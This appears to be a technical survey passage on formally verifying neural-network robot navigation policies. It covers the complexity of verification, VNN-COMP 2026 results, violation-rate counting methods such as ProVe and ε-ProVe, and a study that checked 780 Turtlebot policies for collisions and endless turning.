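For ReLU networks with linear constraints on inputs and outputs, deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed "yes" answer in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here, given a list of the active neurons, solving one linear program is enough to confirm that a violation exists. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

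The standard way to show this is to translate a problem known to be hard into a verification query. The problem is usually 3-SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the network has one hidden layer and two outputs.

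Each clause needs only one neuron. For "a or b or not c", the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. If the first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' values, it equals 1 only when every clause is true.

The network must also exclude values such as 0.5, which two neurons per variable can do. The expression ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. If the second output is the sum of these expressions, requiring it to be at most zero forces every input to be 0 or 1. A verifier that returns SAT has therefore found a solution to the formula, and UNSAT means the formula has none.

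Because verification is NP-complete, a polynomial-time verifier would imply P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers think that this is false, but nobody has proved it. Even if P and NP differ, NP-completeness does not prove that verification must take exponential time, because the fastest possible verifier might need more than polynomial time but less than exponential time.

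Researchers base stronger claims on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. The translation above uses only one neuron per clause and two per variable, so if the conjecture is true, verification needs time exponential in the number of neurons.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent on the order of n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, co-writer Lance Fortnow points out that the results that assumed ETH do not become false. They do lose their support, so verification may still need exponential time, but this argument is no longer a reason to think so.

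The new algorithm does not provide a faster verifier either. Computational Complexity explains that it applies to 3-SAT and its variants with longer clauses, but not to NP problems in general, because translating other problems into 3-SAT often requires far too many variables. Translating a verification query, with its real-valued inputs and weights, would probably require too many as well.

Even for 3-SAT, the improvement is only theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will beat CDCL, the technique that NeuralSAT uses.

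All the complete verifiers described here take exponential time in the worst case, because the number of cases or boxes can double with every split. Typical running times can be much shorter. The 3-SAT benchmark has formulas with up to 100 variables, and hence up to 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, yet four tools solved all 100 formulas in the 2026 competition, with a time limit averaging about 100 seconds per formula. These formulas were random, but one of the same size designed to be difficult could take much longer.

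The results also show that finding a violation is much easier than proving that none exists. NNV found solutions for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove that any of the other 50 were unsatisfiable.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the best public comparison of these tools. The organisers run all of them on hardware of equal cost and award 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a timeout and −150 for an incorrect answer. They rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

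Alpha-beta-CROWN won in both years. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN scored 2,344.0 in the main track, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6 and PyRAT with 1,813.6. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, or about 94%. Vibecheck was new to the competition, and a two-person team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the methods described above, including intervals, linear relaxation with tuned slopes, star sets and branch and bound.

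Many of the benchmarks contain image classifiers, but four involve control and have networks more like a navigation policy. The time limits in the table are averages calculated from each benchmark's total time, except the ACAS Xu limit, which Ladner and colleagues give directly.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Time limit per query | Tools that solved all | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
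| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds | 3 | 98.9% |
| cersyve (safety certificates for control tasks) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | about 90 seconds | 3 | 91.7% |
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a simulated quadrotor) | 275 | 6 | 80 | about 27 seconds | 2 | 11.2% |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | about 15 minutes | 9 | 90.0% |

When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, the queries took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck now solve all of them within the limit of about two minutes, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47.

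The quadrotor benchmark shows that a small network can be hard to verify. Its network has only 275 parameters, fewer than the Turtlebot policy's 483, but only alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries. NNV came next with nine, all of them counterexamples, and only the top two tools proved any of the 68 true properties. Nine tools solved the taxiing benchmark, whose largest network is hundreds of times bigger. The longer time limit explains part of this contrast, but the properties also differ. A stability proof has to show that a quantity decreases after every step, often by a small amount, so the bounds must be very tight.

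Alpha-beta-CROWN has improved on this type of problem in particular. In 2025, its developers added a method that discards parts of a region already known to be safe and tightens the bounds on the rest. Kaulen and colleagues report that the method more than halved the running time for stability proofs.

None of the benchmarks in the main track is a mapless navigation policy. The ACAS Xu results suggest that current tools should quickly decide a wide box property on a small Turtlebot policy, since that policy is much smaller than the ACAS Xu networks and the type of query is similar. But the Turtlebot policy has nine inputs instead of five, and the quadrotor results show that even a small network can be difficult to verify if the margins are narrow.

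Marzari and colleagues consider the verifiers Marabou, ModelVerification.jl and alpha-beta-CROWN directly applicable to trained reinforcement-learning policies. ModelVerification.jl is a Julia toolbox that combines linear relaxation with splitting. They add that some of the methods based on bounds are complete only if they split exhaustively or use a linear programming solver. Marabou and ModelVerification.jl did not compete in 2025 or 2026, so there is no recent comparison of their speed with that of the leading tools.

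The labels "sound" and "complete" also need care. The survey lists PyRAT as sound only, but its developers state in the 2025 competition report that it is complete for ReLU networks given enough time. SobolBox, another competitor, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and returns UNSAT if it finds none. Its developer acknowledges that these UNSAT answers are not sound. SobolBox still reported 115 of the ACAS Xu properties as proved in 2026 and received no penalty, because they all happened to be right.

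Tools with sound algorithms also make mistakes. The competition's organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT in 2026 as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, 86 of them on a single text-classification benchmark. Alpha-beta-CROWN had one such answer on a benchmark designed to expose unsound verifiers by hiding counterexamples where ordinary attacks miss them. Running a second, independent verifier on every UNSAT result is therefore sensible for a safety-critical robot. A stronger safeguard is a verifier that writes out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. The competition does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues list them as a longer-term goal for it.

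## How much of the region is unsafe, and what does that number mean?

A verifier nearly always returns SAT, meaning that a violation exists, for a wide property, whether the policy fails in one corner of the region or almost everywhere. For example, 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks violate a standard property about an intruder that is far away and much slower. A verifier can give a counterexample for each of the 34, but that doesn't help in choosing the safest. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to argue for counting the violations instead.

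### The violation rate

Corsi and colleagues introduced the violation rate, which is the share of the precondition's volume on which the policy breaks the property:

violation rate = volume of violating inputs / volume of the precondition

The made-up policy has two inputs, distance d in [0, 0.05] and goal angle g in [−1, 1], and drives forward whenever 10d + 0.5g ≥ 0.8. These unsafe inputs form a triangle with corners at (0.05, 0.6), (0.05, 1) and (0.03, 1) and an area of ½ × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.004. The whole input box has an area of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so the violation rate is exactly 4%.

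The diagram divides the box into 100 equal cells and marks those where the policy drives forward at the cell's centre:

```
distance d
0.04-0.05   . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . # # #
0.03-0.04   . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . #
0.02-0.03   . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
0.01-0.02   . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
0.00-0.01   . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
            g = -1                            g = 1
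```

A violation rate of 0% is a weaker result than UNSAT, because violations at single points or along lines have no volume. If the policy's forward score were 0.2 lower, forward would tie with turn at the corner d = 0.05, g = 1 and score lower everywhere else. A verifier would return SAT because of that corner, but the violation rate would be 0%. A low rate also doesn't make a policy useful, since a robot that only turned left would score 0% on this property and never reach its target.

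### ProVe

Corsi and colleagues built ProVe to compute the rate. It uses branch and bound with plain intervals, but continues after finding a counterexample. It also identifies boxes in which the forward score's interval lies entirely above those of the other actions, adds their volume to the unsafe total, and splits only the boxes that remain undecided. In the made-up policy, for example, the box with d in [0.048, 0.05] and g in [0.95, 1] has turn scores from 1.475 to 1.5 and forward scores from 1.63 to 1.7, so the whole box counts as unsafe.

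ProVe needs many boxes because it uses plain intervals, but it can process many of them in parallel on a graphics processor. On the 15 standard ACAS Xu properties, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, compared with 25,527 seconds for Neurify, an earlier verifier based on linear relaxation. Neurify was faster on several of the easy properties, where loading the data onto the graphics processor took up most of ProVe's time.

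Splitting could go on forever along the border between safe and unsafe inputs, since some of the new boxes always straddle it. ProVe therefore stops splitting at a smallest interval size, ε. For the Turtlebot, Corsi and colleagues set ε to the precision of the lidar, so the result is exact only to that precision. The border also adds a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Halving every interval roughly doubles the number of boxes along the border for two inputs, but multiplies it by about 2⁸ = 256 for nine.

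Corsi and colleagues compared six aircraft networks that had all reached the maximum reward, including the one that broke their two wide rules on about 5% of the region. They estimated collisions by comparing each network's advice with the correct action in a dataset of dangerous situations, so their "collisions" are wrong decisions, not simulated crashes.

| Violation rate | Estimated collisions |
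|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

Both measures rank the networks in the same order, although the networks could not be distinguished by reward. The measures are not proportional, since between the last two rows the violation rate halves while the estimated collisions fall to about a fifth. Some agreement is unsurprising because both columns count wrong single decisions. The table supports using the violation rate to rank networks, but not to predict how often a network will fail.

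### Exact and approximate counting

Marzari and colleagues call the exact version of this task #DNN-Verification, where # stands for "number of". They assume each input has a limited number of decimal places, so there are finitely many combinations to count. In their example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, each with two decimal places, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations. The network violates the property on 8,951 of them, or 87.7%.

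Counting the inputs that violate a safety property is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. The proof uses a translation from 3-SAT in which each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violations also counts the assignments. Counting is at least as hard as ordinary verification, because the count also shows whether any violation exists.

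Their exact counter uses an ordinary verifier and asks it two questions about each box:

- Does the box contain a violating input? If not, the whole box is safe.
- Does the box contain a safe input? If not, the whole box is unsafe.

If the box contains both safe and unsafe points, the counter cuts it in half and checks each half the same way. For networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, this took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, the counter had not finished after 24 hours.

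CountingProVe, an approximate counter, counts violations in only a small part of the region and scales up the result. It draws random violating inputs and cuts the region at their median along one input dimension, so that about half of the violations lie on each side. It then keeps one side at random and repeats the process until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count.

In the made-up policy, the median of the violations along g is about 0.883. The part above this cut takes up 5.86% of the box, and 34.1% of that part is unsafe. Doubling the unsafe share of the box to include the violations in the discarded part gives 0.341 × 0.0586 × 2 = 4%, the correct rate. The part below the cut is much larger and only 2.1% unsafe, but the same calculation gives 4%.

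Real cuts rarely divide the violations this evenly, so a single run can be far off. The estimate is still right on average, because CountingProVe chooses each side with equal probability. To get a lower bound, it divides each estimate by 2^β and takes the smallest result from t runs. The probability that this bound is too high is below 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this limit is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

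CountingProVe took about four hours on each of five ACAS Xu networks that violate the property about slow intruders. It placed the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01% for one network and between 2.35% and 5.22% for another. All five intervals overlap, so they don't show which of these networks is the safest.

### How accurate is random sampling?

A much simpler method is to draw random inputs from the precondition, run the network on each and count the violations. Marchesini and colleagues tested this on ten mapless-navigation policies from various stages of training, with three wide properties. Using 100 samples for each check, they obtained an average violation rate of 76.00%, compared with 76.53% from ProVe. Because sampling took only about 0.05 seconds, compared with about 157 for ProVe, they could use the estimate as a penalty during training.

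The close agreement is partly a result of averaging over ten policies and three properties, which at 100 samples each makes 3,000 samples. For one policy and one property, an estimate near 76% from 100 samples has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 samples per check, the average was 76.17%, which is 0.36 points below ProVe's figure. Chance should cause an error of less than 0.1 points at that sample size, so the remaining gap probably has another cause, such as ProVe's smallest interval.

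Small violation rates are harder to detect by sampling. For the made-up policy, 100 random samples would all miss the unsafe 4% with probability 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. If the unsafe share were 0.1%, they would miss it about 90% of the time. Marchesini and colleagues accordingly state that their estimate gives no formal guarantee, and they checked the finished policies with ProVe.

Sampling can bound the share of the region that violates the property, with a chosen level of confidence, but it cannot prove that there are no violations. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 independent samples are enough to estimate this share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. The required number of samples does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. This does not contradict the #P-completeness result, which concerns exact counting.

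CountingProVe took 246 minutes to place the violation rate of one ACAS Xu network between 0.45% and 5.01%. In their later work on listing safe regions, Marzari and colleagues drew a million random samples for the same network and property in 0.6 seconds and found a violation rate of 0.75%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of about 0.59% to 0.91% for that estimate, again with 99% confidence. Plain sampling was therefore faster and more precise here, though CountingProVe might do better when violations are too rare for random samples to hit.

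### Finding out where the policy is safe

A single percentage doesn't show which inputs are unsafe, which a robot needs to know to avoid them at run time. Marzari and colleagues built ε-ProVe to list the safe parts of a precondition as boxes. It splits the region as ProVe does, but replaces interval propagation with sampling. It draws n random inputs from each box and lists the box as safe if all of them are safe, or unsafe if all are violations. If the results are mixed, it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size. Boxes still undecided at that size are not listed as safe.

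The method needs enough samples to make a lucky result unlikely. Suppose that less than a fraction R of a box is safe. The probability that n random inputs are nevertheless all safe is then below Rⁿ. For all m boxes on the list to be correct with probability α, each one has to be correct with probability α^(1/m), which gives

n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m))

For R = 0.995, α = 0.99 and m = 100, this is about 1,837 samples per box. Increasing m to 10,000 adds only about 900.

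In the formula, m is the number of boxes on the final list, but ε-ProVe also tests larger boxes that it later splits, and one of those could pass by luck too. A cautious user would therefore set m to the total number of boxes tested. Doubling m adds only about 140 samples per box.

With these settings, there is a 99% probability that every box on the list is at least 99.5% safe by volume. Up to 0.5% of each box may still be unsafe, and the list does not show where. The robot might also visit that 0.5% far more often than its volume suggests.

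A separate guarantee sets a minimum on how much of the safe volume ε-ProVe finds. If the safe region can be divided exactly into boxes with sides of at least kε, the list contains at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of its volume, where d is the number of inputs. This guarantee is weak for policies with many inputs. With 22 inputs, the minimum is less than 1% of the safe volume when k = 10 and about 64% when k = 100.

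For one mapless-navigation policy with 22 inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, ε-ProVe found 545 safe boxes in about a minute. They covered 64.72% of the precondition, compared with a safe share of 67.59% estimated from a million random samples. For a second policy, ε-ProVe returned a single box covering the whole precondition in 0.4 seconds. Marzari and colleagues then confirmed with VeriNet, a conventional verifier, that this policy had no violations.

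### Shorter lists of regions

The preimage of an output is the set of inputs that lead to it. The unsafe region is the part of the forbidden action's preimage that lies within the precondition. Boxes can follow a slanted border only in steps, so a more accurate description of a region like the triangle in the made-up policy needs more boxes.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) presents RF-ProVe, a method that tries to cover a preimage with fewer boxes. RF-ProVe labels about 20,000 random inputs according to the network's output and trains many shallow decision trees on them. Each tree splits the inputs with a short series of tests such as "is d above 0.03?", so every path through it defines a box. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes that contain only inputs with the output of interest, then tests them with fresh samples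 and discards any box in which it finds an exception. It needs about 1,380 samples per box for 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box gives the output of interest.

The authors compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, which only returns boxes that it has proved correct. The table shows the results for a simulated aerospace control task, where the target was to cover 90% of the preimage:

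| Method | Boxes | Preimage covered | Wrong inputs in the boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

Without the fresh samples, RF-ProVe returned 308 boxes for this task, and 3.4% of their contents were wrong. On a smaller aircraft problem, PREMAP and RF-ProVe both needed 15 boxes, so whether one method needs fewer boxes than the other depends on the task.

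If the boxes describe unsafe inputs, the coverage column matters more for safety than the error column. A list that covers 90% of the unsafe region omits the other 10%, and a robot relying on the list would treat those inputs as safe. A list of safe boxes avoids this problem because the robot can treat everything outside them as suspect. The robot would then be too cautious in some safe situations, and a small share of the inputs inside the boxes would still be unsafe.

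### Sampling inside a verifier

Sampling can also speed up linear relaxation, which gives tighter output bounds when the bounds on each neuron's input are tighter. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and two hidden layers. The true output ranges from −33 to 18.9, but CROWN's bounds are −42 and 24.3, and plain interval bounds are −56 and 32.

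PT-LiRPA runs the network on random inputs and uses the lowest and highest values seen at each neuron as its limits. These limits can be too narrow but never too wide, so the final bound is tighter but no longer certain. On image classifiers, PT-LiRPA certified input changes up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers could, with at least 99% confidence. It also gave answers on some competition problems that conventional verifiers had left undecided.

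The basic guarantee is again that the bound holds on at least a fraction R of the region's volume, with a chosen confidence. For the Turtlebot policy with 32 neurons, R = 0.995 and 99% confidence, the formula requires about 52,000 samples per neuron. If the only question is whether at least 99.5% of one region is safe, sampling the final decision takes far fewer samples, since 919 safe results in a row give the same confidence.

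PT-LiRPA also addresses the size of the error. A guarantee about volume does not show whether the policy's margin on the remaining 0.5% is slightly or far below the bound. Marzari and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, to estimate how far the true minimum may lie below the lowest value observed. This makes the result more informative than a count of safe samples, though it is still probabilistic and not a proof.

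### Does the rate limit how often the robot fails?

Corsi and colleagues claim that the violation rate is an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. Their evidence comes from CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. They plotted the states that the policy visited in 10,000 episodes next to the states that violated a safety property, and found the violations in rarely visited states. This supports the claim for that policy but doesn't show that it is true in general.

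The rate equals the probability of a violation only if every input in the precondition is equally likely. Marzari and colleagues interpret it in this way, as the chance that a uniformly random input violates the property. For a real robot, the probability of a violation while it is in the region is

P(violation) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over the violating inputs

where p(x) is the density of the inputs that the robot actually meets. If p is at most c times the uniform density everywhere, this probability is at most c times the violation rate. Without such a limit on p, a small rate is compatible with any probability up to 100%.

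The made-up policy shows how easily the claim can fail. A robot approaching an obstacle enters the region at its outer edge, d = 0.05, where the policy drives forward for every g from 0.6 to 1, a fifth of all goal angles. The policy therefore breaks the property on 20% of entries if all angles are equally likely on arrival, which is five times the violation rate, and on every entry if the goal always lies at an angle above 0.6.

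The claim may still often hold, because training corrects mistakes in situations that the robot meets frequently, so the remaining violations tend to lie in unusual ones. Some may also involve combinations of readings that no real room produces. But a policy influences which situations the robot meets, as Marzari and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey. If it has learned to cut corners, the robot will spend more time close to walls. Two policies with the same violation rate can therefore fail at very different frequencies in the same building.

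Comparing the violating inputs with recorded runs can show whether those inputs lie on the robot's usual path. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) plots a surgical robot's violating states beside the states visited in 1,000 episodes. The policy trained with a collision penalty had a mean violation rate of 3.07%, compared with 27% for one trained without it. Recorded runs reflect only the conditions in which they were made, so a new building or a different mix of goals would require new recordings.

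PROVEN and randomized smoothing instead assume a distribution of random noise and bound the probability of a wrong output when that noise disturbs a known input. This suits questions about sensor noise, but the survey calls the noise assumptions restrictive, and those assumptions do not describe where a robot will drive.

A model of how actions change the situation makes it possible to calculate the probability of an accident. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) divides the states of an aircraft encounter into cells, determines which actions the network might choose in each, and computes the highest probability of eventually reaching a near mid-air collision. This probability is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know than the violation rate, which measures a share of volume. But it depends on the model of the encounter, whereas the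 violation rate requires only the network and the precondition.

Even a correct probability of violation counts all violations equally, although creeping towards a wall is less serious than hitting it at full speed. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) describes a method that lets the user sort outputs into levels of severity. In the paper's example, a robot can tolerably mistake a "yield" sign for a "stop" sign, because both belong to a group of critical signs, but not for a speed limit sign. The verifier can then report the level of a violation. In simulated tasks where a robot works with a person, the method ranked harmful inputs by severity, though the ranking depends on which errors the user judges tolerable.

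## What has verification found in navigation policies that passed their tests?

Amir and colleagues trained 780 policies for the Turtlebot, each with a success rate of at least 96% in training. They had no reason to prefer one policy to another based on these rates. They then ran a verifier on all 780, and only two passed every check.

### Collisions in 752 of 780 policies

For each of the three algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO), the team started from 52 random seeds and kept five versions per seed that differ only in how long they trained. This gives 260 policies per algorithm, or 780 in total. The policies are less varied than that total suggests because they come from only 156 starting points.

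Amir and colleagues ran 4,680 queries to check six properties of each policy. Three of these, the collision properties, forbid a step towards a close obstacle when the robot has room to turn. The other three concern endless turning on the spot.

The verifier, Marabou, usually answered a collision query within seconds. It found that 752 policies, about 96%, violate at least one of the three collision properties. Of the 28 that passed all three, 24 were trained with PPO, four with Reinforce and none with DDQN. The queries included a margin, so a policy failed only if moving forward scored clearly higher than both turns. Without the margin, the number of failures could have been higher but not lower.

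A 96% success rate is compatible with this result because it allows for failures in up to 4% of runs. A policy could also fail the check even if it handled nearly every situation in a property's region correctly.

### How to check for endless turning

A robot that turns on the spot forever avoids collisions but never reaches its target. Ideally, a verifier would prove that the robot always reaches its target, but that is difficult to express without a map. Amir and colleagues used a weaker requirement, that the robot must not get stuck turning on the spot.

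A single decision cannot violate this requirement, so the query has to contain several copies of the network, one for each decision. It also has to connect their inputs, because otherwise the verifier could report a loop that depends on an obstacle vanishing between decisions and could not occur in a real room.

The team made this connection simple by spacing the lidar beams 30° apart, the same angle as one turn. After a turn to the right, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before, so the seven readings shift by one place:

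```
before the turn:      l1  l2  l3  l4  l5  l6  l7
after a right turn:       l2  l3  l4  l5  l6  l7  l8
```

For example, if the middle beam, l4, measures 40 cm to an obstacle, the beam just left of the middle will measure 40 cm after the turn. Only the l8 reading is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to it changes by 30°. With turns of 20°, no beam would point in an old direction, so all seven readings would be new. Amir and colleagues call this method a sliding window. It rules out impossible sequences and gives the verifier fewer combinations to search.

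They used it to look for two kinds of loop:

- In an alternating loop, the robot turns right and then left. The query needs two copies of the network, one choosing each turn. After the second turn, the readings are the same as at the start, and since the policy has no memory, it repeats the two turns forever.
- In a full-circle loop, the robot keeps turning in one direction. Twelve turns of 30° bring it back to its original heading, so the query needs 12 copies of the network that all choose the same turn. Left and right circles are separate properties.

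These loops are the only ways this robot can turn on the spot forever among stationary obstacles. It has 12 possible headings, and a policy without memory always makes the same choice at the same heading. If the robot ever reverses direction, it returns to a heading where it already chose the opposite turn, and it alternates between the two turns from then on. If it never reverses, it completes the circle. A policy that passes all three checks could still drive around a room forever, because that loop includes forward steps.

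The queries exclude cases where obstacles block the robot on every side, so a loop is a clear flaw. Whether the robot loops can depend on small details. In one simulated example, it alternated between left and right forever. When the team added an obstacle 30° to its left, the readings changed and it drove to the target, so a test with that obstacle in place would not have revealed the loop.

### The cost of longer queries

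Marabou usually answered collision queries (32 ReLU neurons) in seconds, alternating-loop queries (64 neurons) in minutes and full-circle queries (384 neurons) in hours. Of the 4,680 queries, 9.6% (about 450) hit the 12-hour limit without an answer. All of them were full-circle queries, and they made up about 29% of that group.

The published violation percentages for full circles are uncertain because they leave out unfinished queries. For Reinforce, Marabou found violations in 125 of the 520 queries, and the published figure of 30.7% counts only the queries that finished. The true share of all 520 could be as low as 24%, if none of the unfinished queries has a violation, or as high as 46%, if all of them do.

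A newer verifier might settle some of these cases. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that replaces Reluplex with a different search procedure, preprocesses about 60 times as fast, and uses a linear solver that takes less than half the time. Amir and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so other researchers can repeat the queries.

### Differences between training algorithms

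The table gives the results for the 260 policies from each algorithm. The last row gives the number of cases in which further training made a policy violate a property that an earlier version had satisfied.

| | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that violate a collision property | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Policies with an alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full-circle violations, share of finished queries | 44.8% | 30.7% | 12.4% |
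| Properties forgotten with further training | 21 | 10 | 1 |

PPO did best overall and produced the only two policies that passed all six checks. But it was much more prone to alternating loops than Reinforce, so the best algorithm depends on which failure matters most. Almost all (96%) of Reinforce's full-circle violations were turns to the right, while the other two algorithms produced about as many left circles as right ones.

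To measure forgetting, Amir and colleagues checked the family of five versions from each seed against the two full-circle properties. They called a family unstable if one version satisfied a property and a version with more training violated it. Each algorithm had 52 families, which gave 104 pairs of a family and a property. Forgetting occurred in about 20% of the pairs for DDQN and about 1% for PPO. The lower rate for PPO fits its design, which limits how far one update can change the policy. There may be more cases among the checks that timed out.

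Unsafe inputs can also move during training without any visible change in performance. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) maps these inputs for policies that move around a small grid while avoiding obstacles. Between updates 440 and 500 of one training run, the share of inputs that were unsafe fell by more than half in one cell near the bottom of the grid and rose about elevenfold in another near the top, although the versions performed similarly in ordinary tests.

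A proof therefore applies only to the version of the network that the verifier checked. Even brief extra training requires a new check, including for properties that held before.

### Choosing a policy that is safe but not timid

Amir and colleagues propose using verification for model selection, by training many policies, discarding those that fail, and choosing among the rest. This leaves the networks unchanged but requires a large pool, since only two of 780 policies survived. Running the three quick collision queries first can save a lot of time, because they eliminate 752 policies and leave 84 loop queries for the other 28, instead of 2,340 for the whole pool. The team ran all the queries on every policy because they also wanted to compare the algorithms.

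A policy can avoid collisions by keeping so far from obstacles that it takes long detours or never reaches a target near a wall. To identify such policies, Amir and colleagues measured what they call bravery. They restricted the lidar readings to values at which the robot could safely move forward, then had Marabou search for an input in that range on which the policy does so. The desired answer is SAT, which means that such an input exists. UNSAT means that the policy never moves forward in these situations.

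They varied the limit on the middle beam to find the shortest distance to an obstacle ahead at which the policy will still drive forward. They used a binary search between 0.18 and 1 metre, to the nearest centimetre, which takes about seven queries. The bravery score is the inverse of this distance.

One of the two surviving policies will go forward when the obstacle ahead is 0.42 metres away, while the other needs 0.88 metres. Their scores are about 2.4 and 1.1, so the first is the better choice if the target may be close to a wall. However, the score reflects only the shortest distance at which a policy will ever go forward. Marabou has to find just one input on which the robot does so at 0.42 metres, and the same policy may not go forward at that distance in many other situations.

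Network size also matters when building the pool. Corsi and colleagues compared the four best navigation policies at each of several sizes. On average, 1.69% of inputs were unsafe for networks with two layers of 32 neurons, compared with 4.59% for six layers of 256. Intermediate sizes fell between these values, but policies of the same size varied so much that only the largest networks were clearly worse. Small networks are also easier to verify, so there is little reason to use a larger one if a small one can perform the task.

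### Would a simple attack have found the same violations?

A gradient attack, the kind of search that alpha-beta-CROWN runs first, is much faster than full verification and needs no special software. Amir and colleagues tried a standard attack, the Basic Iterative Method, on the 2,340 collision queries, starting at the centre of each region and taking 40 steps.

The attack found 1,421 violations and Marabou found 2,126, so the attack missed 705, or a third. An attack also cannot prove that a property holds, so a user could not have told these 705 cases from the 214 queries that had no violation. A user who selected policies based on the attack's results would have accepted many unsafe ones.

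The attack used in the comparison is fairly weak, though. It searches from a single starting point, so it can get stuck where small changes no longer help, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN starts from many random points. A stronger attack would probably have found more of the 705 violations.

### From a violation to a crash

Amir and colleagues ran policies on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that those with violations behaved badly, so at least some of the violations were not artefacts of impossible sensor readings. The trials do not measure how often such flaws occur.

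Corsi and colleagues trained navigation policies for the TurtleBot 4, with 15 lidar readings and continuous control of speed and turning rate. They selected five policies with good test results and used ProVe to find inputs for which the policies violated a set of safety properties. Then they started the simulated robot in states close to those inputs and counted collisions.

| Policy | Success rate | Collisions in ordinary tests | Unsafe share of inputs | Collisions when started near unsafe inputs |
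|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2% | 1.4% | 23% |
| 1 | 94% | 1% | 1.9% | 17% |
| 2 | 94% | 2% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 3 | 98% | 1% | 2.1% | 20% |
| 4 | 95% | 1% | 0.8% | 19% |

The robot crashed about 10 to 20 times as often when it started near an input that verification had found unsafe as it did in ordinary tests, so the violations mark situations that are dangerous in practice. About four out of five of these runs still ended without a collision, partly because the robot started near the unsafe inputs and not exactly at them.

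These situations were dangerous because of the particular network, not because of a location that would be hard for any policy, such as a tight corner. When the team started the other four policies near the unsafe inputs of policy 0, those policies collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as in ordinary tests. Counterexamples from one policy are thus a poor test for another, even if both had the same training.

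The unsafe share does not predict the ordinary collision rate in this table. Policy 3 has a larger unsafe share than policy 0 but half as many collisions. The table covers only five policies, with collision rates of 1% or 2%, so it is too coarse to rule out a weaker connection. Four policies from another algorithm, TD3, also had ordinary collision rates of 1% to 2%, although their unsafe shares ranged from 1.0% to 6.5%. Their collision rate near the unsafe inputs rose steadily with the unsafe share, from 12% to 34%.

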